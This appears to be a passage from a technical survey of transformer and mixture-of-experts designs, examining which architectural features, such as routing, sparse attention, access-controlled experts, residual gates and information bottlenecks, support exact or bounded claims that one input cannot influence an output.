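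Some routing supports a narrow static claim. In its first few MoE layers, DeepSeek-V4 selects experts by applying a fixed hash function to the token's ID. The rest of the prompt therefore can't change which experts run at a position in those layers, and anyone can look up which experts a given token uses. The rest of the prompt can still influence what those experts compute, because attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into the residual stream that the experts take as input.

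### Sparse attention

Some recent models select tokens in much the same way. In the sparse attention of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small module called an indexer scores every earlier token, and the main attention uses only the K tokens with the highest scores. The others get an attention weight of exactly zero. *ADIndex* (2026), which uses K = 2,048, gives the score of position s for a query at position t as

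I_ts = sum over j of w_tj · ReLU(q_tj · k_s),

where j runs over the indexer's heads, q and k are its own queries and keys, and w weights the heads.

These zeros don't support a static no-influence claim, for the same reason that the selection step in weight-sparse transformers doesn't. Changing a token the model doesn't attend to can raise that token's score enough to displace one that it does. With 100,000 earlier tokens, the model attends to about 2% of them, but the indexer scores them all, so changing any of them could change which ones the model attends to.

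Newer versions narrow the choice in stages. In the decoder of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), an earlier indexer selects a pool of candidates, and later indexers choose only from that pool. The pool depends on the prompt, so an entry excluded for one prompt could be included for another. A sliding window, by contrast, excludes tokens by their distance, whatever the text.

### When tokens compete for an expert

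The routing described so far selects each token's experts using only that token's stream vector. This preserves the causal mask and keeps different users' inputs in a batch separate. In some designs, tokens compete for experts, which can create influences that an ordinary transformer doesn't have.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains that developers usually limit how many tokens each expert can process, to keep the load balanced. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) defines this limit as

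C = γ · (average number of tokens per expert).

For example, if 64 tokens each choose one of 8 experts, each expert receives 8 tokens on average. With γ = 1, an expert chosen by 10 tokens discards 2, which go without its output. Under some rules, which tokens it discards depends on the order of the sequences in the batch. One user's output can then depend on another user's request, even though no weight connects the two. The labels of Küchler and colleagues' Batch Isolation Checker would mix at such a step, because the step compares tokens from different users.

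Competition between tokens can also let later ones affect earlier ones despite the causal mask. In expert-choice routing, each expert selects the tokens that score highest for it, so a later token can take an earlier token's place. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that in a model with 9 such layers, each using 2 of 16 experts per token on average, the selections could leak more than 50 bits per token about later text. In one training run, making the experts choose from groups of only 512 tokens caused an abnormal drop in the loss. Shuffling the tokens before selection removed the drop, which suggests that the model had been using information about the tokens it was supposed to predict.

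*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) avoids the competition by giving each expert a fixed cutoff when the model is in use. A token goes to an expert if its score for that expert exceeds the cutoff, regardless of other tokens' scores. The number of experts per token can still vary, as in expert-choice routing. Other work increases sharing between requests. To speed up serving, *XShare* (2026) gives a whole batch a common budget of experts, even when the batch mixes four kinds of task. An operator who adopts such a method would need to check whether one request can change which experts another gets.

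Separately, batching causes rounding differences in any transformer. In an MoE model, a tiny difference could send a token to a different expert when two experts' scores are nearly equal. The evidence that this makes MoE models less stable is weak. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt in five different batches and got four distinct answers from an MoE model and two from an ordinary one. In a repeat of the test, the MoE model gave two distinct answers and the ordinary model gave one.

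### Selecting experts by access rights

A company might want to train a coding assistant on all its private code, even though each employee is allowed to see only some of it. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design for this case, which selects experts based on what the user is allowed to access.

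They divide the training data D into domains d_1, ..., d_m, such as separate code repositories. Let S be the set of domains a user may access, and let M_D(S, x) be the output distribution for prompt x from a model trained on D. Non-interference then requires

M_D(S, x) = M_D′(S, x)

for every prompt x and every pair of datasets D and D′ that agree on all the domains in S. The prompt is the same on both sides, and only the inaccessible training data changes.

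Tiwari and colleagues start with a model trained on public data and freeze it. For each domain, they add small modules called adapters, one before each MLP, and train them only on that domain. If θ stands for the public weights and e_j for the expert trained on domain j, then

θ = train(public data)
e_j = train(θ, d_j)
output = F(x, S, θ, the experts e_j with j in S).

No inaccessible domain appears in the last line, so changing an inaccessible domain can't change the output. This applies the path rule to training and use together. The result holds whatever weights training produces, and the experts can be as dense as any other network.

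The function F also has to choose among the accessible experts without using inaccessible data. A router trained on all the domains would break this rule even if it ran only permitted experts, because its choice between two of them could depend on data from a third, inaccessible domain. One of the paper's gates uses BERT to turn part of the user's text into a vector, compares it with an average vector for each accessible domain, and picks the closest matches. It also favours domains with more training data, but measures each domain's size as a share of the accessible data only.

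The model then combines the chosen experts' predictions, giving more weight to those that better predicted the preceding text. If that text was three times as likely under one expert as under the other, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the first expert gives the next word a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.4, the combined probability is 0.7.

A faster gate in the same paper does not quite meet the definition, although Tiwari and colleagues present it as secure. It groups all the domains by similarity in advance, including those the user cannot access, and then considers only experts from the group nearest to the user's text. Suppose that domains A and B are accessible, C is not, and their average vectors lie on a line at 0, 4 and 10. Splitting them into two groups puts A and B together, so a text near A can use both experts. If C's data moves its vector to 5, B joins C's group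 and the text can use only A. C's data has then changed the output, even though C's expert never ran. Grouping only the accessible domains would fix this.

### Accuracy and cost

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design with GPT-2 on comments from 50 Reddit forums and with OPT, another early language model, on 79 code repositories. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The reductions below are relative to the public model:

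| Model | Reddit comments | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, all domains accessible | 38% | 44–62% |
| One model fine-tuned on all domains | 48% | about 75% |

The second row has no access control. With access to only one forum, the average reduction was 11.5%, because that forum was often barely related to the text. Access to many related forums could largely make up for lacking the one the text came from.

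The design increased response time by at most 1.9% and memory use per GPU by up to 13%. However, it ran three experts at once on three GPUs, so it needed much more extra hardware than the small delay suggests. Merging the experts' weights into one model before running it avoids the need for extra hardware, but this reduced perplexity on Reddit comments by 29% instead of 38%.

### What the guarantee covers

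The guarantee covers training data but not the prompt. If an employee isn't allowed to use the payroll expert, changing the payroll files used in training cannot change the assistant's answers to that employee. But if someone pastes a payroll file into the prompt, the model can use every word of it, and that information can reach the answer through all the usual paths in the dense residual stream. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases where an authorized colleague passes on the payroll expert's output.

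Any part that runs for every user must be trained only on data that every user may see. In this design, that includes the embeddings, attention heads, MLPs, normalization, output layer and the BERT model that the gate uses. If training on payroll files updated even one attention head, the files would influence the outputs that every user receives.

### FlexOlmo and later designs

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to larger models and to data whose owners won't share it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text. Each data owner then copies the model's MLPs to make an expert and trains it on their own data alongside the original MLPs, keeping the originals and the attention heads frozen. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, the experts also work together when combined.

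Each owner also trains one row of the router matrix. Removing an owner's expert and router row removes the influence of that owner's data, provided nothing else in the model depends on those data. With eight experts, four active for each token, the combined model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

The model scored 52.4 with an optional step that weakens the guarantee. After combining the experts, Shi and colleagues tuned the whole router on public texts that resemble the private data. They found these texts with a classifier trained on the private data, so each private dataset can affect every row of the router. Deleting one owner's expert and row leaves that influence in the other rows. The strict version, which omits this step, scored 51.3.

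The ability to opt out also does not guarantee that data stays secret while it is included. Shi and colleagues gave the models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether the models could reproduce the continuations. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included, and 0.1% from the public model, which had not trained on them.

Keeping the shared parts frozen becomes harder in the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that freezing these parts made their experts much worse at this stage, probably because the model has to learn new behaviours as well as new facts. They therefore let each expert's training change the shared weights during reinforcement learning, averaged the resulting weights, and trained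 a router on examples from every domain. The combined model performed well, but removing its mathematics expert wouldn't remove the influence of the mathematics data on its attention heads.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) also gives up the exact guarantee in exchange for a single training run that uses less compute. Its method, GRAM, adds a removable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and the operator turns modules on or off without a learned router. But training on sensitive text also updates the shared weights with some probability, which is 0.5 in the main experiment. Setting this probability to zero would not be enough for an exact claim, because GRAM also turns on random modules while it trains the shared weights on ordinary text. What a module learned from sensitive text can then affect how the shared weights change.

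Roland and colleagues instead measure how much ability remains after they remove a module. In a test on children's stories, a model without the module for stories about deadlines did as well on those stories as a standard model that had completed 61% of its training. A model that had never seen such stories matched the standard model at 65% of its training, presumably because other stories teach much of the same language. Removing the module was thus about as effective as leaving the data out, but the similar results don't prove that the data has no influence.

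In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) keep the exact form of the no-influence claim by freezing an existing MoE model and adding private experts to two of its layers. Before the router picks the top K experts, software outside the model checks the user's authorization and sets the scores of all forbidden experts to minus infinity, which nothing in the prompt can reverse. No private expert ran in 96 test events without valid authorization, including attempts to imitate a privileged user.

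Huang and Singh separate this from whether the private experts are useful. In a model from the Qwen family, the private experts raised the score on one software tool-use test from 50.7% to 72.0%, but on another the score went from 15.0% to 14.4%. Huang and Singh also stress that blocking the private experts doesn't show that the public model lacks the ability, since its shared attention heads and public experts may do something similar.

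Modular access control is also awkward for developers who publish their models' weights. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) points out that they would have to withhold some modules, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing, and distribute the rest securely to each group of authorized users.

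## Gates and bottlenecks on what is written to the residual stream

A gate on what a component writes to the residual stream supports a static no-influence claim only if it is fixed at zero. An access-controlled mixture-of-experts model can shut off an expert this way, because software outside the model forces the expert's gate to exactly zero. Most gates in other designs only shrink the write, which leaves every path in place, and a gate that the model computes from its input gives that input one more way to have influence. Limiting how much information a write can carry gives a weaker guarantee, usually a cap on average influence.

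### Soft gates and fixed gates

A gated layer multiplies its output by a number g before adding it to the stream:

x_l = x_(l−1) + g · f(x_(l−1)).

Models often compute g with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose value is always greater than 0 and less than 1. Even σ(−20) is about 0.000000002, so a component with an output of 5 would still add about 0.00000001 to the stream. Softmax weights are also always positive. Both functions are real-analytic, so the argument behind the injectivity theorem applies to them, and ordinary training almost never removes an influence that such a gate permits.

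Like an expert router, a gate that the model computes from its input adds an implicit flow, because a coordinate that the component never reads can change how much the component writes.

A gate that doesn't depend on the input avoids this problem. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) sorts designs for the residual path by whether the architecture fixes the weights, training sets them once, or the model computes them for each input. Training sets them once in ReZero, which has one learned number per layer, and in DenseFormer, which has one for each pair of an earlier and a later layer. Training is unlikely to leave any of these numbers at exactly zero, but a developer can set one to zero afterwards, much as Transformer Programs fix their one-hot gates.

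Setting a layer's gate to zero in ReZero removes everything that layer writes to the residual stream, for every prompt, and anyone can check this by looking up the gate's value. In DenseFormer, a zero weight removes only the direct connection between two layers, so the layers between them can still pass the information on. In both cases, the claim of no influence is about the edited model.

### Manifold-constrained hyper-connections

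Hyper-connections replace the residual stream with several parallel streams, typically four, each as wide as the original. This might seem promising for no-influence claims, since two streams that never interact can't influence each other. But the design makes them interact in every layer. In the notation of *DeepSeek-V4*, the update is

X_(l+1) = B·X_l + C·f(A·X_l),

where X_l has one row per stream. A contains one weight per stream and blends the streams into a single input for the layer f. C contains another weight per stream and distributes the layer's output among them. B is a 4 × 4 matrix that mixes the streams with each other.

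In the original version, B could be any matrix, which made large models unstable. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that in a 27-billion-parameter model, the combined effect of B over many layers could amplify a signal about 3,000 times. Its solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires B to be doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the total over all streams stays the same. The product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the property holds at any depth. The largest amplification fell to about 1.6. It exceeds 1 because the procedure that computes B stops after 20 rounds.

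If two streams hold 10 and 2, and B has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), then after one layer they hold 9.2 and 2.8, ignoring what the layer itself writes. After ten such layers, they hold about 6.4 and 5.6. The total is still 12, but each stream now contains a large share of the other's original content.

The procedure cannot produce a matrix with zeros, although the definition of a doubly stochastic matrix allows them. For example, it cannot produce the identity matrix, which is doubly stochastic and would leave the streams unmixed. The procedure takes the exponential of every raw score, which makes all the entries positive, and then repeatedly divides the columns and rows by their sums, which keeps them positive. If the raw scores for two streams are 0 on the diagonal and −5 elsewhere, the resulting matrix has 0.9933 on the diagonal and 0.0067 elsewhere.

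*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) examined the learned matrix B in three designs of this kind and found it concentrated near the identity, with small off-diagonal entries. The streams may therefore mix very little through B.

Even with an exact identity matrix, the streams would affect each other through the layers. The weights in A and C come from sigmoids, which are always positive, so every layer reads from and writes to every stream. If the streams hold 10 and 2 and A weights each by 0.5, the layer's input is 6. If the second stream changes to 4, the input becomes 7, which can change what the layer writes to the first stream. The model also computes A, B and C partly from all the coordinates of all the streams, so each stream can affect the weights applied to the others.

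Manifold-constrained hyper-connections therefore don't force any connection to zero. They still preserve the no-influence claims that a standard transformer already supports, because they work on one position at a time and can't carry information between tokens or users.

They are meant to make training better and more stable, and they seem to do so. Xie and colleagues report that the 27-billion-parameter model's final loss was 0.021 lower than the standard design's and that its score on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 46.7 to 53.8. Training took 6.7% longer with four streams. DeepSeek has since used the method in its DeepSeek-V4 models.

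A developer could put permanent zeros in A, B and C to separate the streams, but it is hard to predict how much this would hurt performance. In early tests of the original hyper-connections, adding B accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 improvement in loss. This suggests that mixing matters, although the near-identity matrices in trained models suggest that it matters less than those tests imply.

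### Attention Residuals

The Kimi Team, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed the addition itself. In a standard transformer, every earlier output enters the running total with a weight of 1. The total tends to grow with depth, so each layer's contribution becomes a smaller part of it, and later layers have to produce larger outputs to have much effect. *Attention Residuals* replaces the sum with a weighted average:

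h_l = α_0·v_0 + α_1·v_1 + ... + α_(l−1)·v_(l−1).

Here h_l is the input to layer l, v_0 is the token's embedding and v_i is the output of layer i, counting attention and MLP layers separately. The weights come from a softmax over the scores

s_i = w_l · N(v_i),

where w_l is a learned vector for layer l and N is normalization. This is attention over layers instead of positions. The vectors w_l start at zero, which gives all the sources equal weight at the beginning of training.

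Suppose that layer 3 reads one coordinate from three sources, and that a change elsewhere in layer 1's output raises that layer's score from 0 to 2:

| Source | Value | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Layer 1 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Layer 2 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Weighted average | | 8.4 | 6.6 |

No value in the table has changed, but layer 3 now receives much less of layer 2's output. A plain sum would be 15 in both cases, although the normalization after it would also let the change through.

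Every weight is positive, so Attention Residuals keep all the direct connections between layers. A layer also can't reduce the weights on all its sources at once, because the weights must add up to 1. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) calls this the lack of a "null pathway" and says it causes some unusually large values inside these models.

The design does make connections easier to cut. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that the full version has to keep every earlier output separate. Bhaskar and colleagues had to arrange this separation specially in an ordinary transformer. A developer could set one layer's score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later positions, making its weight exactly zero for every prompt.

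The Kimi Team tested a version with zeros of this kind, along with several others, in a model with 32 layers:

| How each layer combines earlier outputs | Loss |
|---|---|
| DenseFormer | 1.767 |
| Standard addition | 1.766 |
| Attention over the last 8 layers and the embedding | 1.764 |
| Static weights in place of attention scores | 1.749 |
| Attention over blocks of 4 layers | 1.746 |
| Attention over all earlier layers | 1.737 |

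Only the design in the third row forces connections to zero. It loses most of the benefit of Attention Residuals but is still no worse than a standard transformer. The zeros rule out only direct influence, as with sliding-window attention over tokens. Layer 1 can't influence layer 20 directly, but it can do so through layer 9 and then layer 17.

Still, this window allows a no-influence claim that a standard transformer doesn't. If a developer replaced the outputs of eight consecutive layers with constants, no earlier layer's output could influence the layers after them. In a standard transformer, the skip connections would carry earlier outputs past the replaced layers. The claim doesn't cover the tokens, because every layer can read the embeddings.

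Static weights would also help an analyst, because the gates would no longer create implicit flows. The 32 layers have only 528 such weights, not counting the output, so an analyst could inspect them all. It is unclear how much they reduce performance. One static version had a loss 0.012 above that of full attention, while DenseFormer, which also uses static weights, did no better than plain addition.

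Large models use the block version, which needs less memory. It adds up the outputs within each block of layers and applies attention to the totals, so later blocks can't give two layers in the same block different weights. Each block has six layers in the Kimi Team's 48-billion-parameter model, so setting a block's weight to zero would cut six direct connections at once. According to the team's scaling tests, the block version matches the loss of a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much computation, and it adds less than 2% to response times. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on Attention Residuals, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of eight layers.

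### An information bottleneck on every attention head

A designer can add noise to a write, instead of scaling it, so that it carries only a limited amount of information. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, did this to every attention head of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps a residual stream for each. Attention is again the only way for information to move between streams, and because there is no causal mask, a single attention layer gives every patch a path to every other. ViT-Tiny has 12 layers with three heads each, so there are 36 bottlenecks.

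In each bottleneck, a small encoder network turns the head's output Δ into a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each coordinate of a message z. The model then samples z from the normal distributions with those means and deviations, and a decoder turns z into the update that the head writes to the stream. The decoder receives only z, so the update can't contain more information about Δ than z does.

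Training adds a penalty for messages that depend on Δ. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here between the message's distribution and a standard normal one. For one coordinate it equals

KL = ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

If μ = 0 and s = 1 whatever the head computes, the KL is zero and the message is pure noise. For the message to carry information, the encoder has to move μ or s away from these values, which raises the KL. Training minimizes the classification loss plus β times the total KL, so a larger β penalizes communication more.

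The average KL is an upper bound on the information transmitted because

average KL = I(Δ; z) + KL(overall distribution of z, standard normal).

I(Δ; z) is the mutual information, the average amount of information z carries about Δ. The last term is never negative. Suppose a head sends one of two equally likely signals, μ = 1 or μ = −1, with s = 0.1. The signals hardly overlap, so the message carries one bit, or 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The KL is 2.31 nats, so the bound holds but is loose.

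Murphy trained a series of models with different values of β on photographs from 100 classes:

| Communication between patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (attention removed) | 69.2% |
| About 0.1 nats of KL per patch | 70–71% |
| About 1 nat of KL per patch | 72–73% |
| Bottlenecks with no penalty | about 77% |
| Unmodified ViT-Tiny | 78.2% |

Over much of this range, each tenfold increase in KL added roughly the same number of points. Without attention, the patches often disagreed widely, with more than 50 different classes among their top choices for a single image. They agreed more as communication was penalized less. The model without attention does well partly because this task needs little communication. Removing attention would probably hurt text prediction far more, since a language model without it could use only the latest token.

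A strong penalty left most heads inactive. Murphy counted a head as active if its KL exceeded 0.01 nats for at least one patch in the test images. One head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, 14 at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01. The single head active at β = 10 seems to carry information to a patch about whether it is part of a repeated pattern. When Murphy pasted copies of a patch elsewhere in an image, the head's message to that patch shifted further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64.

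The inactive heads aren't completely shut, so the trained model still doesn't support an exact claim, but it would be a good starting point for one. A developer could delete the 35 inactive heads from the β = 10 model, probably with little effect on its accuracy. The remaining head is in the last layer, so in the first 11 layers each patch's stream would depend on that patch alone, whatever the image, whereas in a standard vision transformer it can depend on other patches after the first layer.

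The claim would not extend to the model's answer. ViT-Tiny classifies an image by averaging over all the patches, so every patch can influence the result even if no attention head is left.

### What a limit in bits guarantees

A limit on average information bounds average influence. By Pinsker's inequality, if a message carries I nats about an input, then learning the input changes the probability of any event that depends only on the message by an average of at most √(I/2). This bound is 0.1 for 0.02 nats, but 0.5 for 0.5 nats, which rules out very little.

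The main weakness of an information limit is that it limits an average. Suppose a component writes zero unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it writes a random 20-bit password. If one prompt in a million contains the phrase, the write carries only about 0.00004 bits per prompt on average, but anyone who knows the phrase can obtain all 20 bits. This is the same problem as with the function that returns b only when a equals 7, except that here the exception is measured as negligible instead of being missed.

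Murphy's measurements show how unevenly a model can distribute its allowed information across patches. At β = 10, 99% of patches received an update of less than 0.5 nats from the head, and most received almost the same uninformative one. Only a small minority received informative updates. An average of 0.1 nats per patch would allow one patch in 1,000 to receive 100 nats if the rest received none.

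The average also depends on the data. Murphy's figures come from photographs like those used in training, and an attacker could choose images on which the heads transmit much more. The bound requires the model to keep adding noise during inference. Replacing the random message with its mean would make the model's answers repeatable, but the KL would then no longer limit how much information the message could carry.

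Even a single bit can also have a large effect, such as changing an answer from "yes" to "no". An information limit is therefore more useful for protecting confidentiality, which depends on how much an observer can learn, than for preventing manipulation.

A designer could instead limit every message, not just the average. If the model fixed s at 1 and kept μ between −1 and 1, the KL would be at most 0.5 nats per coordinate for any input, including one that an attacker chose. An analyst could prove this from the design without running the model. Transformer Programs have a similar limit, because a head that writes one of eight values passes on at most three bits per position. These limits still allow some influence, which adds up. At three bits per position, 1,000 positions can carry 3,000 bits, enough for a short paragraph of text.
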